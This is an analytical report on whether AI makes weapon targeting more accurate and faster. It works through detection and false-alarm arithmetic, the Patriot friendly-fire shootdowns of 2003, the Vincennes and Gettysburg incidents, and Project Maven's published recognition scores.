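# Claims that AI makes weapon systems more accurate and faster: the evidence, the failures and the safeguards

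## What it means for a weapon to be more accurate or faster

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search images for targets, plan attacks and steer weapons. Commanders, ministries and suppliers defend this use mainly by claiming that AI makes attacks more accurate and faster. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran during Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reports that on 11 March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the American side of the war with Iran as head of US Central Command, said AI tools can finish in seconds work that once took "hours and sometimes even days". A day later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO* (2026) quoted Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, as saying that America can now target "more precisely, more accurately, more quickly". Palantir is the company behind the Maven Smart System, the US military's main software for combining intelligence,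 finding targets and planning strikes. On 28 August, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said that AI saves analysts up to 90 per cent of the time they spend searching photos and video for signs of the enemy, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Штучний інтелект шукає цілі для ударів по ворогу* (2026).

Cooper and the ministry gave times but no error rates. Karp promised both accuracy and speed without defining either. Each term can refer to several measures, and one can improve while another gets worse.

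### The steps of an attack

*Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) explains that targeting begins long before anyone fires and continues after the weapon lands. Officers use many acronyms for the steps, and a common one stands for find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. This means someone has to find a possible target, identify it, decide whether to attack it, strike, and assess the result.

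POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives an example in a 2026 briefing on a British project to link sensors, commanders and weapons. A radar picks up what may be an enemy tank. A reconnaissance drone flies over to confirm it, and software matches the tank to the best weapon nearby, perhaps a gun or an armed drone. A commander then decides whether to fire, and after the weapon fires, somebody checks what it did.

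Planners call a target of opportunity a dynamic target. In a planned campaign, most of the work comes well before the strike. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes how that work is divided. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A specialist pairs targets with munitions, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders for each unit. Days or weeks can pass between judging a building to be a target and launching the missile, and the building's use can change in that time.

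AI is used at different points in this sequence. Decision-support systems find, rank or recommend targets or plans, and people approve them. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes the operator's screen in one such system. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around a possible target in satellite or drone video. The operator selects it, compares the available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the effect. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this process used to require staff to move detections by hand through eight or nine separate systems.

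Terminal guidance steers a weapon through the last stretch of flight, usually towards a target that a person has already chosen. Ukrainian firms sell it so that a drone can carry on after jamming cuts the link to its pilot. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon system, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Patriot and Aegis air defence systems of the 1980s could already do this against incoming missiles and aircraft when operators switched them to automatic mode (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*).

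The differences between these types can be small. Janes, the defence publisher, spoke to Palantir representatives in May 2026 and understood that parts of the company's software can run almost by themselves, with a person approving a target and the system making the whole connection from sensor to weapon. This is nominally decision support, but how far it differs from an autonomous weapon depends on what the person approving the target knows and how long they have to decide.

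Because these systems vary so much, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that people debating them should avoid the word "AI" as far as possible and name the system they mean. Criticism of one type often does not apply to another. With software that recommends which people to attack, the concern is that users will hand over a grave moral decision to it. For a missile that steers itself for the last mile, the main question is whether it reliably finds the right object. With a group of self-flying combat aircraft under one pilot, the worry is that commanders will come to treat the pilot as a bottleneck.

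The argument weakens advocates' claims just as much, since decades of automatic missile defence are no evidence that software can pick militants out of phone records. But the argument has a limit, which Wood and colleagues partly concede. A tool for sorting intelligence and a tool for nominating targets can make the same mistake, and only the consequences differ. If two systems contain the same image-recognition model, a weakness in that model is evidence about both.

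### Three kinds of accuracy

Suppose a missile lands exactly on a building listed as a barracks in the target list. The building was a barracks ten years ago but is now a clinic.

The hit rate, the share of launched weapons that strike the object their crews aimed at, is perfect because the one missile launched hit its target. Identification accuracy, how often a system or person labels an object correctly, may also be perfect at the last step. If the missile's camera compares the scene with a stored picture and labels this as the building in the picture, the label is right. The failure is in target validity, which is whether the person or object under attack is a lawful military target at the moment of attack. A better missile would only be more likely to destroy the clinic. The American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026 appears to have followed this pattern.

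Software can also identify an object correctly when that object is not a legitimate target, as may have happened in Syria in 2019. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Image-recognition software from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that later produced the Smart System, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that two of the men inside died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat told reporters that the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected the claim and never released the results of a second review. Even if Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and a tally of detections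 would record a success.

Even for labelling alone, a single "accuracy" percentage is a poor measure of performance. In a hypothetical example, a drone films 1,000 trucks, 100 military and 900 civilian, and two recognition systems sort the footage.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Military trucks flagged | 30 | 90 |
| Military trucks missed | 70 | 10 |
| Civilian trucks flagged | 10 | 70 |
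| Civilian trucks left alone | 890 | 830 |
| Accuracy (right labels out of 1,000) | 92% | 92% |
| Detection rate | 30 of 100 = 30% | 90 of 100 = 90% |
| Predictive value | 30 of 40 = 75% | 90 of 160 = 56% |

The detection rate is the share of real targets that a system flags. The predictive value is the share of flagged objects that are real targets. Machine-learning engineers call these recall and precision, but "precision" is also used for weapons that land close to their aim point. A manufacturer could advertise both systems as 92 per cent accurate, even though System A misses most of the enemy's trucks, while System B finds nearly all of them but also flags 70 civilian trucks to whoever approves the strikes.

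A program that never flagged anything would score 90 per cent on this footage, because most of the objects counted are civilian trucks. When real targets are rarer, a larger share of the same system's flags are false alarms.

Developers can often move one model from A's behaviour towards B's by lowering the confidence score at which it flags an object. Whether to lower or raise that score depends on the task. A ship's crew under missile attack will accept false alarms to avoid a miss, while someone drawing up a list of people to kill has strong reason not to. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) warns of systems that make both errors, taking civilians for targets while overlooking real threats. The table also treats every military truck as a legitimate target. A marked military ambulance is not one, and a column for "military trucks flagged" would hide the error of flagging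 it.

### Three senses of speed

Response time is the time between first detecting a possible target and acting against it. Suppose it is ten minutes, with eight spent gathering information and two judging whether to attack, and new software cuts the gathering to one minute. The commander could then attack after three minutes, still taking two to judge, after five minutes, taking four to judge, or after ninety seconds, taking thirty seconds to judge. A supplier could truthfully call all three faster, even though the time for judgement ranges from thirty seconds to four minutes.

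Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, recalled that before such software analysts spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it, according to CSIS. If the software shortens only the data gathering, analysts can work faster without losing time for judgement. But witnesses before Congress on 16 September 2026 feared that human approval might not be enough to keep control, because AI leaves people less time to intervene, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

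Tempo is the number of targets attacked in a given period. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives figures of more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran and 13,000 in the first month. A thousand a day is one every 86 seconds, but it does not follow that anyone had 86 seconds to decide, since many people work in parallel and staffs can prepare target files long in advance. Tollast and colleagues trace the scale of the opening strikes to decades of collected data. The figures therefore reveal little about response time and do not isolate what the AI contributed.

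A higher tempo can leave less time for judgement even when no single attack gets faster. A reviewer working a ten-hour shift has twenty minutes per target if there are 30 targets, but two minutes if there are 300. Tollast and colleagues mention a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. Checking each for twenty minutes would take 1,000 hours a day, or a hundred people on ten-hour shifts, yet the software's usual selling point is that it needs fewer people.

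The pace of the strikes also does not show whether they achieve anything. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

### The case for the claims, and what it assumes

There is a serious general case for AI in targeting, which starts with how people perform without it. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, and an American aircraft struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite both as errors that persisted despite large staffs and rigorous procedures. Unlike software, people also get tired and perform worse under stress.

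There is also more imagery than people can review. A technology chief at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's imagery. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody watched the footage. If an imperfect machine doesn't review this material, often no one will, and no one will notice civilians in it.

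Some of the time AI could save is in clerical work that doesn't involve deciding whom to attack. Allocating and scheduling aircraft for a day's missions takes 12 to 18 hours, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco project that software could cut this to a few hours, including review.

Some threats, such as a missile seconds from impact, leave people too little time to make a careful decision. Automatic air defences can identify and respond to an incoming missile faster than a human operator can. According to an earlier POST briefing, such systems have been in use for over 20 years, in 89 countries by one estimate.

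The weakness of this case is that it tends to compare people at their worst with software that works as its makers intend. The Belgrade and Kunduz strikes prove that people make mistakes, but not that a program with the same information would have done better. Toh and Ayoub find that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested. The general case supports statements like Cooper's and Karp's only if five premises hold, and events since 2003 have cast doubt on each of them.

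1. Test scores hold in battle. A model learns from examples, and it may do worse where conditions differ from those examples, a problem that engineers call distribution shift. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the case of a tank recogniser that learned from winter or European scenes and then has to work in a desert. Its stated confidence may be no warning, because such models can give wrong labels with high confidence; engineers would say that their calibration is poor. Nor is a large training set a guarantee. The South Korean firm Hanwha makes an anti-tank missile whose software learned from more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that these would make between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of film and doubt that it is enough. The sum is a little unfair, since chosen stills vary more than consecutive film frames, but the number alone does not reveal whether they include smoke,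 camouflage or burnt-out hulks.

2. An object that a system recognises or hits is a rightful target. This depends on things that a camera may not show, such as what a building is for this year or who is in a car. A system can only be as right about them as the records and people it relies on.

3. Comparisons with humans are fair. The best-known figure for Maven is that about 20 people matched a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the Iraq war of 2003. CSIS traces it to a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024. An exercise is easier than a war, and two decades of better networks and sensors separate the two cells, so the software cannot claim the whole difference. The figure also concerns output per person and contains no count of mistakes.

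4. People catch the machine's errors. Cooper and the Ukrainian ministry both stressed that a human takes the final decision. That protects someone only if the human has the means to disagree and uses them, and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when available evidence shows it is wrong, works against this.

5. Time saved is useful, and it does not come out of checking. The CSIS explainer holds that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, and its reason is that the interface lets people validate the labels. An interface that permits checking is not yet evidence that checking happens. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who favour wider use of these systems, list among the risks that staff will cross-check less because they suppose the software has already done it. They add that AI does not speed up every step equally, so leaders who see the quick steps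 may underestimate how long the judgement calls still take.

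## Automated air defence and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The case for machine speed is strongest in missile defence, where a crew may have only seconds to act. Hawley (2017) argues in *Patriot Wars* that engaging an incoming missile takes too much calculation in too little time for people to take part in every step, and that a large salvo could overwhelm a crew that tried. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot, the Army's main missile defence system, for more than 35 years and has grown less optimistic about automation in that time.

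Near the end of the 1991 Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile that Patriot failed to intercept hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. *Machine Failing* (2024), a journal article on software in military accidents, traces the failure to a timing error in Patriot's software that made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran.

Patriot did much better in the 2003 invasion of Iraq than in the 1991 Gulf War. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted eight interceptions as successes, because enough other sensors had observed them, and the ninth as a probable success. It added that these missiles were fairly slow and did not break up in flight as the Scuds had in 1991. The evidence for 2003 is still far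 better than what the Army had in 1991, when it also announced a success. Joseph Cirincione, who led a congressional investigation of Patriot's record in the 1991 war, said in CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* that the best evidence supported between two and four interceptions out of 44. Most of the Patriots had exploded in the sky whether or not they hit anything, and viewers mistook the explosions for hits.

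### How Patriot classified and engaged targets

A Patriot battery's radar follows objects in the air and keeps a record of each one, called a track. In 2003 the computer compared a track's speed, position and course with criteria engineers had written into the software, then showed the operator a symbol for an aircraft, a ballistic missile or something else. The software could mislabel objects in unfamiliar conditions, as an image-recognition model can, even though it had not learned from examples.

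The computer also used a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery sends out a radio signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies with a code. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. An enemy missile does not reply, so the computer treated the lack of a reply as evidence that a target was hostile, although a friendly jet with a broken transponder would not reply either.

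*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the system's two modes for engaging targets. In semi-automatic mode, the computer identified and ranked threats, but an operator had to authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fired at any track that met the set criteria unless an operator stopped it.

A Patriot engineer told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have accepted almost any risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are more aircraft and more ambiguous tracks. When the Army introduced it in 1984, the guidance for crews was not to use automatic mode. The Army later adapted Patriot to shoot at ballistic missiles, and its apparent success in 1991 changed opinion. Kahn and colleagues found that by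 2002, automatic engagement was the default in official guidance.

### The British Tornado

At 2.48 am on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight towards them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. They fired, and the missile killed both airmen in the Tornado.

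Several safeguards had failed before that minute began:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, though the RAF's board of inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. A descending jet met them.
- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it.
- Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment.
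- The battery's communications kit was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked the wider picture of who was flying where.
- Planners had set the route back to base without taking account of where the Patriots were and where they could fire.

The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have changed the label as the jet's flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their exercises had not focused on recognising false alarms. That training made sense if the label was right, because a crew that delays firing at a real anti-radiation missile may be killed.

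The American investigation put more weight on the aircraft than the British one did. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the transponder for the misidentification and found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules. The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of them concerning Patriot and how the Army used it. In the ministry's account, the system misidentified the aircraft, but the crew launched the missile themselves. Some 12 hours earlier, a battery had fired automatically at a missile that did not exist, before its crew could override it, according to a log quoted in DefenseTech's *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004).

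### The F-16 that fired on a battery

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. According to CBS News, he believed the signal came from an enemy system. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, defended the pilot on the grounds that a plane's warning equipment may not show whose radar it has detected.

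In this case, the pilot made the final misidentification. The published accounts do not establish why the battery locked on to him, but a false alarm of that kind can evidently endanger a battery's own crew even if they never fire.

### The US Navy F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an extra check before any launch. Hawley explains that they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone switched it back to ready.

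Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back from a raid when Patriot screens near Karbala showed a ballistic missile. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who had travelled with the unit earlier in the war, reconstructed what followed from Army sources in *Blue On Blue* (2004). The screens showed the supposed missile coming from inside Iraq and heading for the position of one battery, Echo, with several batteries tracking it. With seconds left, an officer at the battalion's command post ordered Echo to bring its launchers to ready. Two missiles launched at once and killed White.

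Hawley thinks the officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the battery was in automatic mode. Because of the precaution, operating the launcher switch was enough to fire a missile.

Echo's crew could have opened a display of the track's speed to tell whether it was a jet or a missile, but the Patriots launched before anyone checked. If Riggs's sources are right, the same error occurred that night at another battery, Alpha, about 100 miles to the south, where the symbol for White's flight leader also changed to a missile. Alpha's officers had more time because they were further back, and they examined the flight data and held fire despite an order to launch.

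Agreement between batteries had reinforced the error. A Central Command summary quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) says operators at two batteries and the command post became "increasingly confident" because they all detected what they took to be the same hostile missile. But according to *Machine Failing*, Patriot radars close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks through their own pulses. If that happened here, the detections were not independent, because the closeness of the radars would have caused both the false track and its apparent confirmation.

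Accounts differ on what happened next. According to Central Command's summary, the command post ordered the launch and the operators mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley believes the track did not correspond to any real object, and that the interceptor's seeker, finding no missile, locked onto White's aircraft instead. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, which leaves little chance of resolving the disagreement.

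The Army had plenty of warning that Patriot could fire on friendly aircraft. Military exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002 had produced simulated friendly fire, CBS News reports, and in one case Patriots would have shot down four F-16s flying together if the missiles had been real. Before the invasion, Riggs saw an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into a command post shouting at soldiers not to shoot at what turned out to be a Navy jet. An internal Army report described false tracks at a battery in Jordan, but nobody had told the units in Kuwait supporting the Marines about them.

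The day after White's death, Echo battery's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command post and had authority to fire, but its commanders no longer trusted the system and held fire. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures, which suited heavy missile attacks, were a poor match for the war in Iraq. In 30 days, crews faced nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. The base rate, the share of real targets among everything a system observes, was therefore tiny.

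A worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a system flags 99 per cent of missiles and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of friendly flights. Both rates are invented for the example and are not Patriot's. Let T be the number of real targets, N the number of harmless objects, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless objects that the system flags. Then:

predictive value = (d × T) / (d × T + f × N)

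With the board's figures, the share of alarms that are real is (0.99 × 9) / (0.99 × 9 + 0.001 × 41,000), or 8.91 / 49.91, which is about 18 per cent. That is about 9 true alarms for every 41 false ones. Raising the detection rate to 100 per cent would barely change this share, because the system already detects nearly every missile. A lower false-alarm rate or a different mix of traffic would change it a great deal.

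| Situation | True alarms | False alarms | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 missiles, 41,000 friendly flights, 0.1% false-alarm rate | 8.9 | 41 | 18% |
| Same traffic, 0.01% false-alarm rate | 8.9 | 4.1 | 68% |
| 900 missiles, 100 friendly flights, 0.1% false-alarm rate | 891 | 0.1 | over 99.9% |

A crew that believes every alarm would almost always be right in the massed attack in the bottom row, but with the same equipment and training it would be wrong four times out of five in the top row. In Iraq's traffic, 99 alarms in 100 would be real only if the system wrongly flagged no more than about one flight in 450,000.

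The example simplifies in two ways. It counts each flight once, but the board estimated that 60 Patriot units had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft, so even very rare failures could bring one down. It also leaves out that a false alarm doesn't always lead to a shot. Patriot's computers usually corrected false tracks by themselves, according to CBS News, and crews stopped others.

Patriot shot down two aircraft, about one for every 20,000 flights, which a supplier could present as 99.995 per cent accuracy. Hawley counts them as two of 11 engagements, or 18 per cent. CBS News and *Machine Failing* count three of 12 because they include the F-16, although no Patriot fired at it. None of these counts includes the missile launched at nothing before the Tornado was hit.

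IFF is supposed to keep false alarms low, because an aircraft that replies correctly should not be labelled hostile. The board found that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It recommended repairing IFF, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and giving operators more control over what a battery does.

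More human control can also make air defence too slow. After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask, so Hawley judged that the order took Patriot out of combat. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

### The Vincennes, and how the Army and Navy used automation

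Fifteen years earlier, on 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz when the airliner took off and flew towards it. Altitude data from the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending like an attacking fighter, and fired two missiles.

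*Machine Failing* gives reasons to blame the design of Aegis as well as the crew, which weakens the argument for trusting machines more. Aegis had correct data but did not display whether an aircraft was rising or falling, so operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, in their heads or on a scratch pad. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer, RCA, argued unsuccessfully for an indicator for this in the 1970s. One reconstruction suggests that Aegis had also reassigned the airliner's track number to a Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have received the descending plane's altitude. They may instead have mistaken the shrinking distance to the airliner for its altitude. The crew had about four minutes between the first radar contact and the decision to fire.

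Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis because the two systems have very similar automatic functions but the Army and Navy used them differently. The Army made automatic engagement the default and trained crews through what critics called "rote drills". The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify a track, which they could do by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and told crews to get as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that did not reply.

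The Navy's approach gives crews more chances to catch a wrong label if they have time. But the same manual told crews who were short of time and had no correct IFF reply to assume that the contact was an enemy, so even a sceptical crew could end up treating a missing reply much as Patriot's software did. A few accidents cannot establish which service's approach makes fewer mistakes, because an Army battery and a warship do different jobs. Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach is safe from disaster.

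They attribute the Army's errors partly to automation bias, which later experiments have tried to measure. Hawley puts more weight on the demands of the job. A general at Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air defence school, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that people can stay alert reliably in such conditions. After 2003 the Army added more oversight of launches and taught crews to question the computer's labels, but in 2017 Hawley wrote that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not go as planned.

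### The Red Sea and Kuwait

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea against drones and missiles from the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. It fired two missiles at American F/A-18s that were coming in to land, after its crew mistook one of them for a Houthi cruise missile. One aircraft was shot down, but its crew ejected and survived. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

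The Navy's investigation found that faulty identification systems contributed to the shootdown. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had failed repeatedly, and the sailors on watch did not know that it was down. The ship's data link with other ships and aircraft was unreliable, and a radar plane overhead also had problems. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF fault involved software and also affected other ships. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis since the shootdown.

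But the investigators blamed the captain's decision to fire, not an automatic launch. They held him responsible for a decision that was "neither responsible nor prudent", given all the information available to him. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that they considered the incident entirely avoidable and found a pattern of rushed training and poor communication behind it. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. The Navy's public statement, quoted by Janes, listed poor joint training, sailors' failure to challenge mistakes and a lack of cohesion as causes, but did not mention the broken IFF.

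Much less is known about the three American F-15E fighters lost to friendly fire over Kuwait on 1 March 2026, early in the war with Iran. All the crews survived. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reports that many suspected a Patriot battery, while anonymous sources had told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti fighter jet was responsible. Despite its headline, the article contains no evidence that AI or other automation caused the shootdowns.

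On the same day, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba, also in Kuwait. Radar did not detect the drone and no alarm sounded, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026). Anyone setting air defence rules in Kuwait that day had reason to fear both missing an attack and firing on friendly forces.

On 4 December 2026 an American aircraft shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, after Iran had launched drones and missiles at ships and American forces. The pilot ejected safely. Central Command attributes the loss to "incorrect targeting", the Pentagon's new term for friendly fire, and is still investigating. It has not said whether any automated system misidentified the jet.

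## Project Maven and the recognition of objects from the air

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017, used computer vision models, programs that learn to recognise objects from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Patriot's engineers could write down the speed and course that made a radar track look like a missile, but nobody can write such a rule for a pickup truck filmed from a drone, because its appearance changes with the light, the angle and whatever is parked beside it.

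### How a model learns to find objects

To train a model, people first go through frames of drone video or satellite photographs, draw a box around each object of interest and label it. One model might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book about the project.

The model is a long series of calculations with a very large number of adjustable values. During training, it produces boxes and labels for an image, and a program measures how far these are from the ones people made. The program then changes each value slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the model's boxes and labels come close to the human ones, and developers test it on labelled images they kept out of training.

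For every object it finds, the finished model produces a box, a label such as "vehicle" and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. A model's box almost never matches the human one exactly, so testers need a rule for when it is close enough. They usually calculate:

overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside either box

If the model's box and the reference box are 100 pixels each and share 70, they cover 130 pixels in total, and their overlap score is 70/130, or about 0.54. Testers often count a detection as correct if the score is above 0.5 and the model's label is right. A model trained on labelled boxes can learn to tell a truck from a car, but it can learn whether the truck belongs to an enemy only if the labels include that and the difference is visible from the air.

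### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

*Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes the problem Maven was meant to solve: in one case, five people watched drone video all day and still missed a lot. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, wanted software to do the watching. To win approval, a colleague of his paid a startup $120,000 to train a model that put a white dot on chosen objects (Kraus, 2026, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*).

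Officials presented Maven as a tool for intelligence analysts. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, Manson (2026) found that Cukor and his backers intended from the start to use it for targeting. Cukor also pushed the military to take minimally tested models to war because he thought they would improve only through use.

Somalia was one of the first places where Project Maven's software was used, partly because a failure there would cause less trouble. Manson described the results to Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The model examined each frame of video separately, so the box around an object would vanish when the model missed it in one frame and reappear in the next. It also put boxes on everything in view. Analysts found the boxes distracting and soon stopped using the software. The project then sent someone who knew the analysts' work to sit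 with them and adjust it, for example to mark a person without covering a weapon on his shoulder. Opinion began to change during a live raid, when a model detected someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. Even so, Kraus notes, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

Google, an early supplier, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after its employees protested. Cukor asked Palantir for a single screen that would bring everything together, and this became the Maven Smart System.

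The recognition models find objects in images, and the Smart System combines their detections with radar, intercepted signals and other data, from 179 feeds by one recent count. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which relays a 2024 Bloomberg report, describes a map that outlines potential targets in yellow and friendly forces, schools and hospitals in blue. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the software also passes a proposed strike up the chain of command for approval and can store the damage assessment afterwards. The software can save staff a great deal of time even if its models mislabel trucks, so faster work is not evidence of better recognition.

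The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing Maven for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to find Russian equipment and pass the locations to Ukrainian forces, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. Every US armed service now uses the system, NATO acquired a version in 2025, and in 2026 the Pentagon made it an official programme of record, according to Air Force Times. American forces have used it to choose targets in Iran.

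In 2023 and 2024, the developers told Manson that people took part at six points in the sequence leading to a strike. Computers were replacing them at three of these points, and at another the person was becoming a supervisor. A person still made the final decision to strike.

### The published scores

The earliest scores come from a trial in December 2017 at an undisclosed location in the Middle East. Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* reports that models searched video from ScanEagle, a small drone, for people, cars and types of building. The table lists these scores alongside later ones.

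| Setting | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East, December 2017, a few days in | About 60% of objects identified correctly | Government Executive |
| Same trial, just over a week in | About 80% | Government Executive |
| Somalia, early use | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| The Philippines | 30% success, for models that had managed 70% in Afghanistan | *Point, click, destroy* |
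| Tests reported in 2024 | About 60% for Maven, 84% for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps | *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* |

The rise from 60 to 80 per cent came during a trial of about eight days, in which the team updated the software six times. This supports Cukor's view that models improve quickly in use. But the developers were tuning the software to the same place where they measured it. A unit that used the same model somewhere new should have expected a score closer to 60 per cent, or lower.

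It is also unclear what "correctly" means in most of these results. Suppose a model finds and correctly labels 80 of the 100 vehicles in some footage, but also puts boxes on 90 rocks and bushes. Its detection rate is 80 per cent, but its predictive value, the share of its boxes that are right, is 80 / 170, or 47 per cent. If the good results from 2017 and the poor ones from Somalia used different measures, both could be accurate even if the models were similar.

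The comparison with human analysts is hard to interpret for the same reason. Maven did clearly worse, but the published account does not explain whether it and the analysts worked from the same images, how long the analysts had or which errors counted. Maven is much faster, and it may also detect things that people miss, as it did in Somalia. If the scores are detection rates, Maven missed 40 per cent of objects and the analysts missed 16 per cent. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss only about 6 per cent of objects (0.40 × 0.16). The real share is probably higher, since an object under trees is hard for both people and software to detect. Even so, Maven's potential to catch what analysts miss is a better argument for the software than any claim that it outperforms them.

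False alarms are a bigger problem when software searches a large area. Long after Maven went into use in Ukraine, it was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Suppose it searched 1,000 square kilometres on the day the Americans passed on 267 locations, and that all 267 were real. It would also have produced 10,000 false detections, so only 2.6 per cent of its detections would have been correct. The area is invented, but at that error rate the quality of the locations the Ukrainians received must have depended heavily on how well the Americans sorted the detections.

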